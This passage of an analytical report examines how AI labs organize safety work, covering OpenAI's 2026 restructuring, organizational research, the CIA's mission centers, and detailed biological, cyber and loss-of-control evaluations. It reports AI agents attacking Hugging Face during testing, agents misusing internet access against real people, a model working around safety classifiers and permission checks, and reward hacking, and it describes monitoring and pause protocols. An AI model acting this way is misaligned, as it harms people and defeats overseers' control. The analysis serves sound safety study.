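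Little has come out since August to settle any of this. The spokesperson described Jain without the word "interim", but as of early December OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a permanent successor to Heidecke or another reorganization of these teams. OpenAI's November account of its protections at each stage doesn't help either, because every stage involves all three leaders' domains.

### Two changes that happened together

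In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put safety under research and divided it by domain. A lab can make either change without the other. OpenAI could have kept Preparedness whole under Glaese, or it could have appointed three domain leaders under a safety chief who reported directly to the chief executive. The arguments about each change also differ, but most coverage treated them as a single story about OpenAI downgrading safety.

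The argument for putting safety under research is that safety staff can influence a model earlier. Chen told Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. If safety staff first see a model when it is nearly finished, they can ask for a delay or another filter, but it is too late to change how the company trained it. By 2026, some of the danger also came before launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during testing, when a safety team focused only on release would not have been monitoring them.

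According to TNW, critics of the July change worry that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Glaese is now responsible both for research progress and for the people who may want to interrupt it. One executive in that position can settle a serious disagreement between the two sides without anyone higher up learning of it, whereas separate executives would have to take it to someone above them, who would hear both sides.

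It is hard to say how much independence OpenAI's safety work lost. Neither PYMNTS nor TNW reports whom Heidecke answered to before July. TNW notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader, which suggests that safety and research may not have been very separate before. Glaese also has a background in safety, having come from alignment research. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive, not Glaese, has the final word on a release.

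Dividing the work by domain can put safety specialists closer to the people who build the models. TNW suggests that warnings filed with a central risk team can go ignored because those who write the assessments are far from those who build the models. A cyber specialist who works beside the engineers can find a problem and get it fixed in the same week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar case for the restructuring, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech, which quotes the *Financial Times*.

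However, the split has this benefit only if the specialists moved closer to the engineers. If they all report to Jain, as OpenAI's spokesperson said, they may be no closer than they were in Preparedness. OpenAI's reply weakens the main criticism of the split, that it gave product teams control over risk decisions, but also the best argument for it. TNW adds that many security organizations have made the same change and called it an improvement, but it gives no examples.

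The main objection to the split is that no single team now sees the risks across all domains. TNW also argues that regulators, reporters and staff could previously point to a named team that was responsible for the decision on a critical threshold. That somewhat overstates Preparedness's role, since it ran the evaluations and others made the decision. The concern about work that spans domains is better founded. Someone has to make sure that the cyber and biology evaluations are equally demanding, and someone has to write the new framework that OpenAI promised in August. OpenAI hasn't said whether these jobs belong to Jain, one of the three leaders or a remaining core of Preparedness. They used to be part of one team's routine, and they could easily be neglected if they become extra tasks for three busy people.

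Some critics see the summer's events as part of a longer pattern. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had promised 20% of its computing power, and that October it dissolved its AGI Readiness team. In early 2026 it broke up a seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment until 2024, told the *Financial Times* that the company was neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". The pattern is a fair reason to doubt how long any safety team at OpenAI will last. It is much weaker evidence about whether to organize by domain, because none of those teams was responsible for a set of risk domains, and OpenAI didn't replace them with domain leaders. Unlike those teams, Preparedness had duties under a published policy, so someone at OpenAI still has to run its evaluations.

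### The Astra slowdown

On August 7, a week after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The Preparedness team had existed to inform this kind of decision. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the definition of Critical, which a model meets if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

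Press accounts tend to merge several slowdowns from that summer, which had different causes:

- After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring.
- From August 7 it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18 a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting.
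- It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, meant for future versions of Astra, until August 28.

Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from the cyber evaluation. The two-week pause was a response to the attack, as OpenAI made fairly plain on September 1, although the company had told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Forlini also wrote on August 18 that OpenAI had determined Astra to be Critical, but in its own post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may" be Critical.

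The evidence for a Critical rating became strong over the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

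A cyber team could do most of that testing, but it couldn't have built all the protections that followed. OpenAI had to guard against both criminals using Astra and Astra taking unauthorized actions, during development as well as after release. This took refusal training, classifiers, alignment work, isolated computing environments and monitoring of the model's reasoning. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. So the people who can stop a training run in an emergency work in teams organized by function, even though OpenAI now has a leader for each risk domain.

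OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company limited access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. On September 1, Glaese had briefed reporters on the Critical finding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The executive responsible for developing such models therefore also explained this model's dangers to the public.

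### What the order of events can't show

TNW observed that OpenAI's restraint came in August, after the team most associated with restraint had gone in July, but added that the sequence doesn't prove a connection. Given these dates, the new structure may have passed its first serious test within days, or it may have inherited the result of work the old team had mostly done already.

The second story is somewhat more plausible for the evaluation. OpenAI ran the decisive tests in the first days of August, about a week after the reported split. A program of cyber evaluations takes longer than that to build, so many of the methods, and probably most of the people, must have come from the earlier arrangement. The threshold and the requirement to have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model were both more than a year old. But the decision to act on preliminary evidence may owe more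 to the new leadership, though OpenAI hasn't said who made it.

OpenAI was also under a lot of outside pressure to be careful. Its agents had just attacked another company, members of Congress were demanding answers, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It told the White House about the delay before anyone required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Almost any structure might have produced a slowdown in those weeks. The attack also doesn't show that the old structure was worse. Agents had worked together for months before the attack without staff noticing, while Preparedness still existed, but a gap in monitoring could have allowed this whether or not one team spanned the domains.

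Too much else changed at once to isolate the effect of either reorganization. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the heads of ethics and safety systems, the chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams among the summer's departures, and cites a Wired report of a messy reorganization of the alignment teams. Staff described frustration and burnout to the *Financial Times*. If OpenAI's safety work got worse in the autumn, the cause could be the loss of experienced people or the new reporting lines. An improvement could be due to the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

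Astra was also a fairly easy case for a company organized by domain, because the danger was clearly in cyber, the framework already had a threshold for it, and the model's results were striking. A model that fell just short of the threshold in two domains would be a harder case, because each domain's leader could truthfully report that there was no need to slow down.

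## What does research on organizations say about grouping people by subject or by skill?

OpenAI changed too much at once in 2026 for its experience to show which grouping works better. Engineering firms, government laboratories and spy agencies have faced a similar choice for decades, and researchers have compared hundreds of their projects. The results give some support to mixed structures in which the person responsible for the outcome has real power. But the main studies judged projects by things like cost, schedule and managers' ratings, not by how well an organization avoids disasters.

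### Who has to keep adjusting to whom

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three ways in which parts of an organization depend on each other. In *pooled* interdependence, units work separately, but the whole organization suffers if one of them fails. An example is a biology team and a cyber team that each run their own evaluations. In *sequential* interdependence, one unit's output is another's input, as when a specialist writes a threat model and an engineer builds a test from it. In *reciprocal* interdependence, units pass work back and forth. Building a cyber classifier at Anthropic seems to be reciprocal, since specialists and engineers hand the work to each other several times.

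Thompson thought that common rules are enough to coordinate pooled work, while sequential work needs a plan. Reciprocal work needs people to keep talking and changing what they do, which takes the most effort. He therefore thought an organization should first group people with reciprocal interdependence, then those with sequential interdependence, and group by similarity of job only when neither applies. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists this rule and his other propositions.

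The rule is a reason to give some links more weight than others in the hypothetical lab with 15 jobs. Keeping methods consistent across domain teams is mostly a pooled problem, while hand-offs between technique teams are sequential, and many become reciprocal once the work starts. With the links weighted this way, domain teams look better than they did in the plain count. Thompson expected organizations that spread similar jobs across groups to set common rules for those jobs and to create liaison posts. For a lab, that could mean one elicitation standard and someone who checks that every domain team meets it.

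Another of Thompson's propositions suggests a mixed structure, in which organizations that handle custom tasks group specialists of the same kind together but send them to task forces to do the work. Which proposition fits a lab better depends on whether testing a new model is fairly routine or a new problem each time. Neither is an experimental result, and Miner's *Sociological Open Systems Theory* describes Thompson's propositions as conceptual.

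### When managers can't keep up

Jay Galbraith's 1974 paper *Organization Design* explains structure as a way of processing information. The more uncertain a task is, the more people have to find out and decide while they are doing it. An organization can use rules for familiar situations, pass exceptions up to managers, and set goals that let staff settle the details. If there are too many exceptions, the managers become overloaded. Galbraith gave four ways to respond:

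- Add slack, such as longer schedules or lower targets, so that fewer problems need a decision.
- Create self-contained units that have all the staff they need. A domain-owned structure does this, at the price of duplicating some specialists.
- Improve the information that reaches managers. Anthropic's plan for central, searchable records of its AI development is an example.
- Let people decide across units without going through a common boss. This can be anything from informal contact to a full matrix.

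Galbraith warned that an organization that chooses none of these will get slack anyway, through lower performance. That risk applies to a lab that trains and releases models more often, as OpenAI said it was doing when it explained its July reorganization. If such a lab neither delays releases nor improves coordination, its evaluations may become less thorough without anyone having decided to lower the standard.

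### Allen's rule for research organizations

Thomas Allen, a management researcher at MIT, found that engineers keep up with their specialties mainly by talking to colleagues. Allen (1986), in *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity*, used this finding to work out when to group engineers by skill and when to group them by project. Skill departments keep engineers up to date but make projects hard to coordinate, and project teams have the opposite effects.

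Allen's rule has three parameters:

1. *dK/dt* is the rate at which knowledge in the engineer's specialty changes.
2. *T*ᵢ is the length of that engineer's assignment to the project, which may be shorter than the project.
3. *I*ₛₛ is the degree to which the parts of the project depend on one another.

How fast knowledge changes and how long the assignment lasts together determine how far the engineer falls behind. Suppose 5% of the useful knowledge in one specialty changes each year, and 40% in another. An engineer who spends four years away from the slow specialty misses about as much as one who spends six months away from the fast one, roughly a fifth in each case. When knowledge changes fast and the assignment is long, the engineer should stay in the skill department and work with the project manager through a matrix. When knowledge is stable and the assignment is short, the engineer should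 join the project team. The more interdependent a project's parts are, the more people it should bring into its team. One project can use both arrangements at once. Allen drew the boundary between them without units, so the rule can be used to rank cases but not to set an exact cutoff.

Allen thought companies usually did the opposite, leaving engineers in their home departments for short projects and forming teams for long ones, when engineers are most likely to lose touch. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980), a study of 50 R&D groups, provides some related evidence. The longer a group's members had worked together, the more isolated they became from important sources of information inside and outside the organization.

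Allen's *Organizing for Product Development* (2001) used four parameters. The added one is the rate of change in the market, shown as *dM/dt* in course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Continuing Discussion of Reward Systems for Engineers & Scientists* (2007). Fast market change favors project teams, which are closer to customers.

### Applying the rule to safety work

Applying the rule means treating each risk domain as a project and each technique as a skill. Assignment length is then nearly the same for everyone, because a domain has no end date. Unless the lab rotates its staff, an engineer assigned to biology could stay for years, which by itself favors technique groups. The other two parameters vary by type of work, and the entries below are rough judgments, not measurements.

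| Work | Change in knowledge | Dependence on other work in the domain | Where the rule puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreaking safeguards** | Fast | Fairly low | Technique group |
| **Sandboxes and elicitation tools** | Fast | Moderate | Technique group, with a matrix link to each domain |
| **Building classifiers** | Fast | High | Near the boundary |
| **Threat modelling in biology** | Slower | High | Domain team |
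| **Threat modelling in cyber** | Fast | High | Near the boundary |

This is close to the small mixed structure of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in 2025. A lab could avoid choosing a permanent group for its classifier builders by making their assignments temporary. An engineer might join the biology team for three months while it designs a new classifier, then return to the classifier group. That would be long enough to cover the constant back-and-forth that worried Thompson, without leaving the engineer far behind in classifier work.

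The analogy works well for these engineers because their specialty applies across risk domains. Someone who builds classifiers for biological risks can learn from a colleague who builds them for cyber risks, and would lose that contact in a domain team.

The rule works less well for domain specialists. Allen's project teams separated specialists from others in their field, whereas a biology team puts biologists together. A biologist is more likely to be isolated in a shared evaluation group, as the only person who understands laboratory work. The domain is both the project and the skill for these specialists, so the rule's two sides no longer conflict. The same is true of the cyber threat modellers in the table, who probably belong in a domain team after all.

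The market parameter has no exact counterpart either. The closest is probably change in the threat, including what models can do and what attackers try. The threat changes quickly, which favors domain teams, but a new jailbreak method also changes the knowledge of the technique, so it can favor technique teams as well.

### What studies of real projects found

The best-known early study, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's *Organization and Environment* (1967), compared six plastics companies, two food companies and two container companies. It measured *differentiation* (how much departments differed in their goals, time horizons and ways of working) and *integration* (how well the departments worked together). Departments that differ more usually find it harder to cooperate, but the most successful plastics companies, whose technology and markets were changing quickly, had high levels of both.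 They used special coordinating departments and teams. The more successful container company was in a steadier business and could rely mostly on its ordinary hierarchy.

Ten companies is a small sample, and the successful ones may simply have had more money to hire coordinators. Still, the result is a reason not to make biologists and classifier engineers work the same way for the sake of harmony. A lab might do better to let them work differently and employ people both groups respect to coordinate between them.

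*The Suitability of Matrix Management for Development Projects* describes a later study by Marquis, which compared projects at 38 firms doing government-funded research and development. Projects run by skill departments were rated higher technically but usually finished late and over budget, while project teams did better on cost and schedule. A lab might reasonably accept a late evaluation to get a better one, so these findings favor technique groups more in safety work than they would for an ordinary product.

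Larson and Gobeli (1988), in *Organizing for Product Development Projects*, reached a different result on technical performance. They compared 540 development projects under five structures. In one, a skill department ran the project, and in another, a separate project team did. The other three were matrices, in which the department heads had more authority than the project manager, equal authority, or less. The equal matrix and the one led by the project manager compared well with project teams on cost, schedule and technical performance. They found little support for the two structures in which the departments dominated.

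In a follow-up study of 546 projects, *Significance of project management structure on development success*, Larson and Gobeli (1989) again found that projects under the two department-led structures were less successful, even after accounting for other causes of success. Projects in a matrix led by the project manager kept to schedule better than those in an equal matrix, and controlled costs better than those run by separate project teams. If a domain lead is like a project manager, these results are evidence against organizing a lab so that technique groups make the decisions and domain specialists only advise.

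Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, examined who had influence in a mixed structure. They surveyed staff in ten organizations, including government laboratories, nonprofits and companies, and analyzed 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the staff had two bosses. Staff rated which boss had more influence over several matters. Senior managers, usually four or five per project, rated performance on a five-point scale.

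Projects did best when the project manager and the department head had similar influence over the team's internal affairs. But Katz and Allen were surprised to find that performance was highest when the project manager had more influence in the wider organization, and lowest when the two had equal influence there. They then checked whether successful projects had made their managers influential, rather than the reverse. The pattern held among projects whose manager had been there for less than two years, too short a time to have built a reputation on the project's success. These projects' average ratings were 3.56 with a dominant project manager, 3.22 with a dominant department head and 3.07 with neither.

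The check helps, but it can't rule out that managers who were already influential got the more promising projects. The ratings may also partly reflect visibility, since they came from senior managers, and influential project managers are good at getting senior managers' attention. The detailed findings also varied somewhat between versions. The 1985 version, which covered 86 teams in nine organizations, found the best performance when the project manager had more influence in the organization but the department head had more influence over technical details.

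A larger problem with applying this to safety is that the project managers in the study were under pressure to finish a product, while a domain lead at an AI lab may need to say that a model isn't ready. Giving a domain lead more power could slow a release, and managers might rate that as poor performance.

More recent evidence is mixed. Lechler and Dvir (2010), in *An alternative taxonomy of project management structures*, wrote that earlier studies had failed to show a significant link between structure and success, which seems to conflict with Larson and Gobeli's findings. Lechler and Dvir blamed the standard categories. Using two samples from the United States and Germany, with over 600 projects in total, they sorted projects by how managers actually ran them and found five types, such as a supervised project manager and an autonomous one. With these types, structure did predict success.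 This is a good reason to distrust the labels on a lab's organization chart. For example, two labs could both have a "biology lead" when only one of those leads can decide how the classifier works without asking for approval.

### The CIA's mission centers

The CIA made a change much like moving from technique groups to domain groups. Before 2015, most of its operators, who recruit spies and run covert operations, worked in different offices and for different bosses from the analysts, who interpret intelligence. The Counterterrorism Center was one of a few exceptions. In March 2015 the director, John Brennan, announced that the agency would bring both professions, along with technical and support staff, into ten mission centers. Six would cover regions and four subjects, according to FedScoop.

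The CIA kept its old departments, called directorates, so the result was a matrix. Brennan (2015) explained in *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce* that each center would have an assistant director accountable for its whole mission. The heads of the directorates would remain responsible for developing officers' careers and professional skills, or "tradecraft".

Brennan's reasons were partly about accountability. He complained at a press briefing that there was often nobody to hold responsible for spying in a given part of the world (Dilanian, 2015, *CIA chief announces sweeping agency overhaul*). Supporters pointed to the Counterterrorism Center. Sitting together could help analysts judge a source's reliability and help operators find flaws in their plans, according to *Intelligence Design* in The National Interest. John McLaughlin, a former acting director who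 advised Brennan, told Dilanian that combining analysts and operators had always produced better work.

Some critics worried about objectivity, because an analyst might hesitate to doubt a source recruited by a colleague at the next desk. A similar problem could arise in a domain team where the same people build a safeguard and test it. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, thought the critics' fear was overstated except in covert action. In Brookings' *The CIA and the cult of reorganization*, he worried more about losing large groups of people with the same skill, which help a profession maintain its standards. He also expected the centers to be slow to adapt to new issues and promotions to depend less on people's work for their center.

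Brennan and Pillar disagreed most directly about gaps. According to the Lincoln Daily News, Brennan told reporters that the centers would cover "the entire universe, regionally and functionally", so that any event would fall under one of them. Pillar replied that every structure has gaps and that future intelligence failures could begin between the centers. Pillar's point seems stronger, since an event can fall under two centers or none. A lab would have the same problem even if its list of domains covered every danger.

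The CIA says the ten centers opened in October 2015. The best public account of what followed is David Ignatius's January 2017 column in The Day, *Keep the CIA on path to 'modernization'*, which draws on interviews with several dozen current and former officers. A few of the most senior spies had quit in disgust. The head of the task force that led the change said that at first there seemed to be more layers and it was harder to get things done. The agency made 14 corrections in March 2016. A senior operations officer still considered the more complicated system valuable because people now consulted each other.

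Officers did their daily work in the centers but still looked to their old directorates for promotion. In almost 80% of the projects Katz and Allen studied, department heads likewise had more influence over pay and promotion, and those projects performed worst. A domain lead who has no say in the careers of borrowed engineers may face the same difficulty, even with formal authority.

None of this shows whether the CIA's intelligence got better. In 2016 Steve Slick, who directed an intelligence research program at the University of Texas, called for an assessment of the results before anyone reversed the changes. The Strauss Center's *Slick on the Ongoing Restructuring at the CIA* (2016) lists the proposed questions, including whether reports from human sources had improved. The CIA doesn't appear to have published such an assessment. In 2026 it reorganized its technology departments again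 and turned the digital directorate that Brennan had created into a Directorate of Mission Systems, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

The US National Security Agency is trying a purer version of grouping by subject. It plans to replace its directorates with five mission centers, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). Two current and former officials told Matishak that the agency's leaders knew the rapid change would "break things". The work was due to begin in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*), so it is too early to judge the results.

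### How much carries over to AI labs

The age of this research matters most for Allen's rule. In 1986 Allen predicted that computers would help people coordinate projects more than they would help engineers keep up with a specialty, because engineers made little use of written material and had to translate it into a form they could apply. Better computers would then favor skill departments. That reasoning is weaker now that an engineer can ask an AI model to explain a new jailbreak paper and adapt its code. But models also make coordination easier, for example by summarizing a biologist's notes for an engineer. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and a lab may need less of either kind of grouping than an aerospace company did in 1980.

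Formal structure probably matters more as safety teams grow or when they work in different offices. Katz and Allen's survey had more than 2,000 respondents, whereas Google DeepMind's safety research group had perhaps 30 to 50 people in 2024. In a group that small, a classifier engineer can walk over to the biologists regardless of who manages whom.

The measure of success in these studies is the hardest part to apply to AI safety. A late or expensive product is visible within a year or two, but a safety team could use a weak evaluation for years without any harm occurring, and its managers might still rate the team highly. Studies of accidents are more relevant to that kind of failure. The project studies are better evidence about everyday cooperation, such as whether an engineer with two bosses listens to both. On cooperation, Katz and Allen's finding about pay and promotion is probably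 the most useful to a lab, because it depends on how people respond to their managers and much less on the technology they work with.

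## What is gained and lost when each danger has its own team?

The main argument for domain teams is that people without the right specialty would get the evaluations wrong. The best way to check this is to follow some evaluations closely, because studies of engineering projects can't show how well a team judges a danger.

### A biological evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic mostly tested Mythos 5.1, which has fewer.

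The work starts with choosing an actor and a scenario. In one scenario, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, wants to make a known weapon. A model that could significantly help this person has what Anthropic calls CB-1 capabilities. In the other, a well-resourced team wants to make a new weapon and would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A model that could take the specialist's place has CB-2 capabilities. The same model could help one a great deal and the other hardly at all, because the person with a basic background lacks know-how that any trained biologist has, while the team can hire trained biologists. A generalist might miss this difference and write one set of hard biology questions to cover both scenarios.

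Specialists then write tasks that represent the steps the actor would have to take. For CB-1, Anthropic used long virology tasks, multiple-choice questions with images, and a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. For CB-2, it worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on harmless substitute tasks, such as predicting which altered versions of a gene-therapy virus would assemble properly.

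It takes a biologist to tell what such a task measures. In the DNA test, Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic puts little trust in that score and plans to drop the test. The automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept others that wouldn't produce a working virus. A generalist might miss this and report the score as reassuring.

The next step is a trial that compares people with and without the model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude without its safeguards. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and had substantially fewer critical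 failures. One such trial had eight to ten people in each group, and Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That report found no comparable trial at six other AI companies.

Anthropic ran a related trial of Claude Mythos Preview on virology protocols in April 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.5 did better than the newer Opus 4.6, so a difference of one failure may be chance.

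One fatal mistake in a long process can make the rest worthless, and it takes a specialist to tell a fatal mistake from a minor one. A generalist would probably average the marks for each step of a plan. *CB Threat Models*, from the same outside summary, reports that graders in another Mythos Preview trial looked for plans that the model had greatly improved and that someone could credibly carry out, but found none.

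A trial that finds no effect can mislead a generalist too. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and saw no benefit from Claude. But the tasks were fairly basic and the people who had only the internet did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help. Anthropic didn't treat the result as strong evidence either way.

For the automated tests, Anthropic sets benchmarks above which it considers a score notable. Mythos 5.1 passed most of them:

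| Test | Threshold it informs | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two long virology tasks** | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| **Virology questions with images** | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| **DNA designs that evade screening** | CB-1 | All 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| **RNA design and prediction** | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above it |
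| **Assembly of altered viruses** | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Above it |

Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2, though it passed both relevant tests and someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that it had. Anthropic considers passing these tests necessary but not sufficient, because designing a new weapon would also take original ideas and good judgment over a long, open-ended project.

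The final judgment therefore depended heavily on experts who had tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, another gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4.

The reviewers' comments are probably the best evidence for using specialists. The model made scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. People who knew how to challenge it usually caught such errors, while others carried them forward. A generalist evaluator could therefore overrate the model by accepting a confident plan that wouldn't work. A generalist could also underrate it by phrasing questions poorly. Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who joined the red-teaming for the first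 time, found they needed their own scientific knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers.

A domain team is well placed to say what a classifier should block, because its members have seen where the model helped most. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It kept the model below CB-2 but added classifiers that restrict access to frontier biology research. The decision was easier for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic treated as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic made the same judgment about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for that model.

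One of Anthropic's exercises complicates the case for narrow specialists. In June, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Perhaps a lab can also evaluate biological risk with fewer narrow experts than it used to need. But even the pairs without a plant specialist included a trained biologist, so the results don't suggest that a software engineer could do the job. In the second exercise, specialists also noticed a tradeoff between resistance genes that the model had missed.

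### A cyber evaluation and its setup error

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went through similar steps for a cyber test called Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The test simulated an attack on a fictional company that does sensitive research. The attacker started with a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

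Specialists mattered most in making the Zero Energy network realistically hard to attack. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier networks for the model to find. Zero Energy had stronger controls and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A generalist might have built a network that looked complicated but had an obvious weakness, or taken success on an easy network as a sign that a model could break into a well-run company.

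*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the models with each other and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. It judged that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical.

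Interpreting even a perfect score takes expertise. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, and the network had automated protection but no staff or AI system responding to the attack. It also had no cloud services, which most real organizations use. A separate assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, since "hardened" can mean several things, but an executive acting on them would need a cyber expert to explain the difference.

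A misconfigured router also let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the fake connections let them skip this step and reach protected internal services and the servers that control user accounts. This probably made the test easier, though it doesn't explain the whole result. The models still had to attack hardened services, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same advantage, never succeeded.

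Cyber experts had designed this network and others had reviewed its security architecture, but somebody had misconfigured it. Checking the finished environment is a different job from designing a realistic one. An evaluation engineer can test which systems the starting machine can reach, compare that with the plan, and read the first transcripts for routes that shouldn't exist. The error shows that somebody needs the time and responsibility for these checks, but a cyber specialist could do them too, so it doesn't prove that a lab needs a separate engineering group.

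Another engineering problem limited the test. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well inside its virtual machines. A cyber expert who can explain why a missing defense matters may still need an engineer to build a test environment that supports it.

Domain specialists may need help from other teams to run evaluations safely, as well as to get accurate scores. In August 2026, AISI, which has strong cyber specialists, disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and new test designs, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most evaluations around the end of September.

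### Why loss of control fits less well

Biological and cyber evaluations mostly measure what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm. That person supplies the intent, so testers can remove the model's refusals and push for its best performance. With loss of control, the model's own tendencies are part of the danger, so removing its safety training could remove or change the behavior testers need to study.

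Capability tests are still useful. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that a model would need basic awareness of its own situation and very good stealth to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. A domain team could run such tests much as a cyber team runs its own, and low scores are reassuring whatever the model's tendencies.

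That reassurance will not last as models improve. Anthropic already considers Mythos 5.1 capable enough for its threat model about misaligned systems to apply, so its risk estimate depends more on how the model behaves and how well the company controls it. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored from internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks turned off. A test with a few hundred tasks would probably have missed these cases, and such behavior is even harder to detect when models notice they are being tested.

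The danger can also arise before anyone outside the lab uses the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment during training and evaluation, including reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) and tampering with infrastructure. By September, OpenAI had a process that could block internal use of a model until it had undergone an alignment evaluation.

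Some of the evidence about misalignment comes from the training process. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for reward hacking and lying in training environments, checked how often the model reasoned about being graded, and analyzed its internal workings. Anthropic's argument about misalignment in its August Risk Report includes a claim about the particular processes that trained its models. Biology evaluators can do most of their work with a finished model and a few earlier versions, but people working on misalignment need access to training data, internal logs and the researchers who understand them.

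A team can also learn about its own danger from other teams' tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A loss-of-control team that learned only from its own tests would have missed that evidence.

Research automation, which labs often group with loss of control, is even harder to treat as a single domain because a model that speeds up research could contribute to almost any danger. Google's threat models for it include criminals developing dangerous AI, dependence on untrusted AI researchers, concentration of economic power, and progress too fast for institutions to adapt. An expert on one of these may know little about the others. Anthropic's evidence on research automation also comes from across the company and includes staff members' everyday experience with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic no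 longer runs its older automated tests of research ability because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them.

A self-contained team would be a poor fit for loss of control, because most of the work has to happen alongside training, security and internal monitoring. A lab can still have someone in charge of this risk, with specialists who write threat models and design tests.

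### The costs of separate teams

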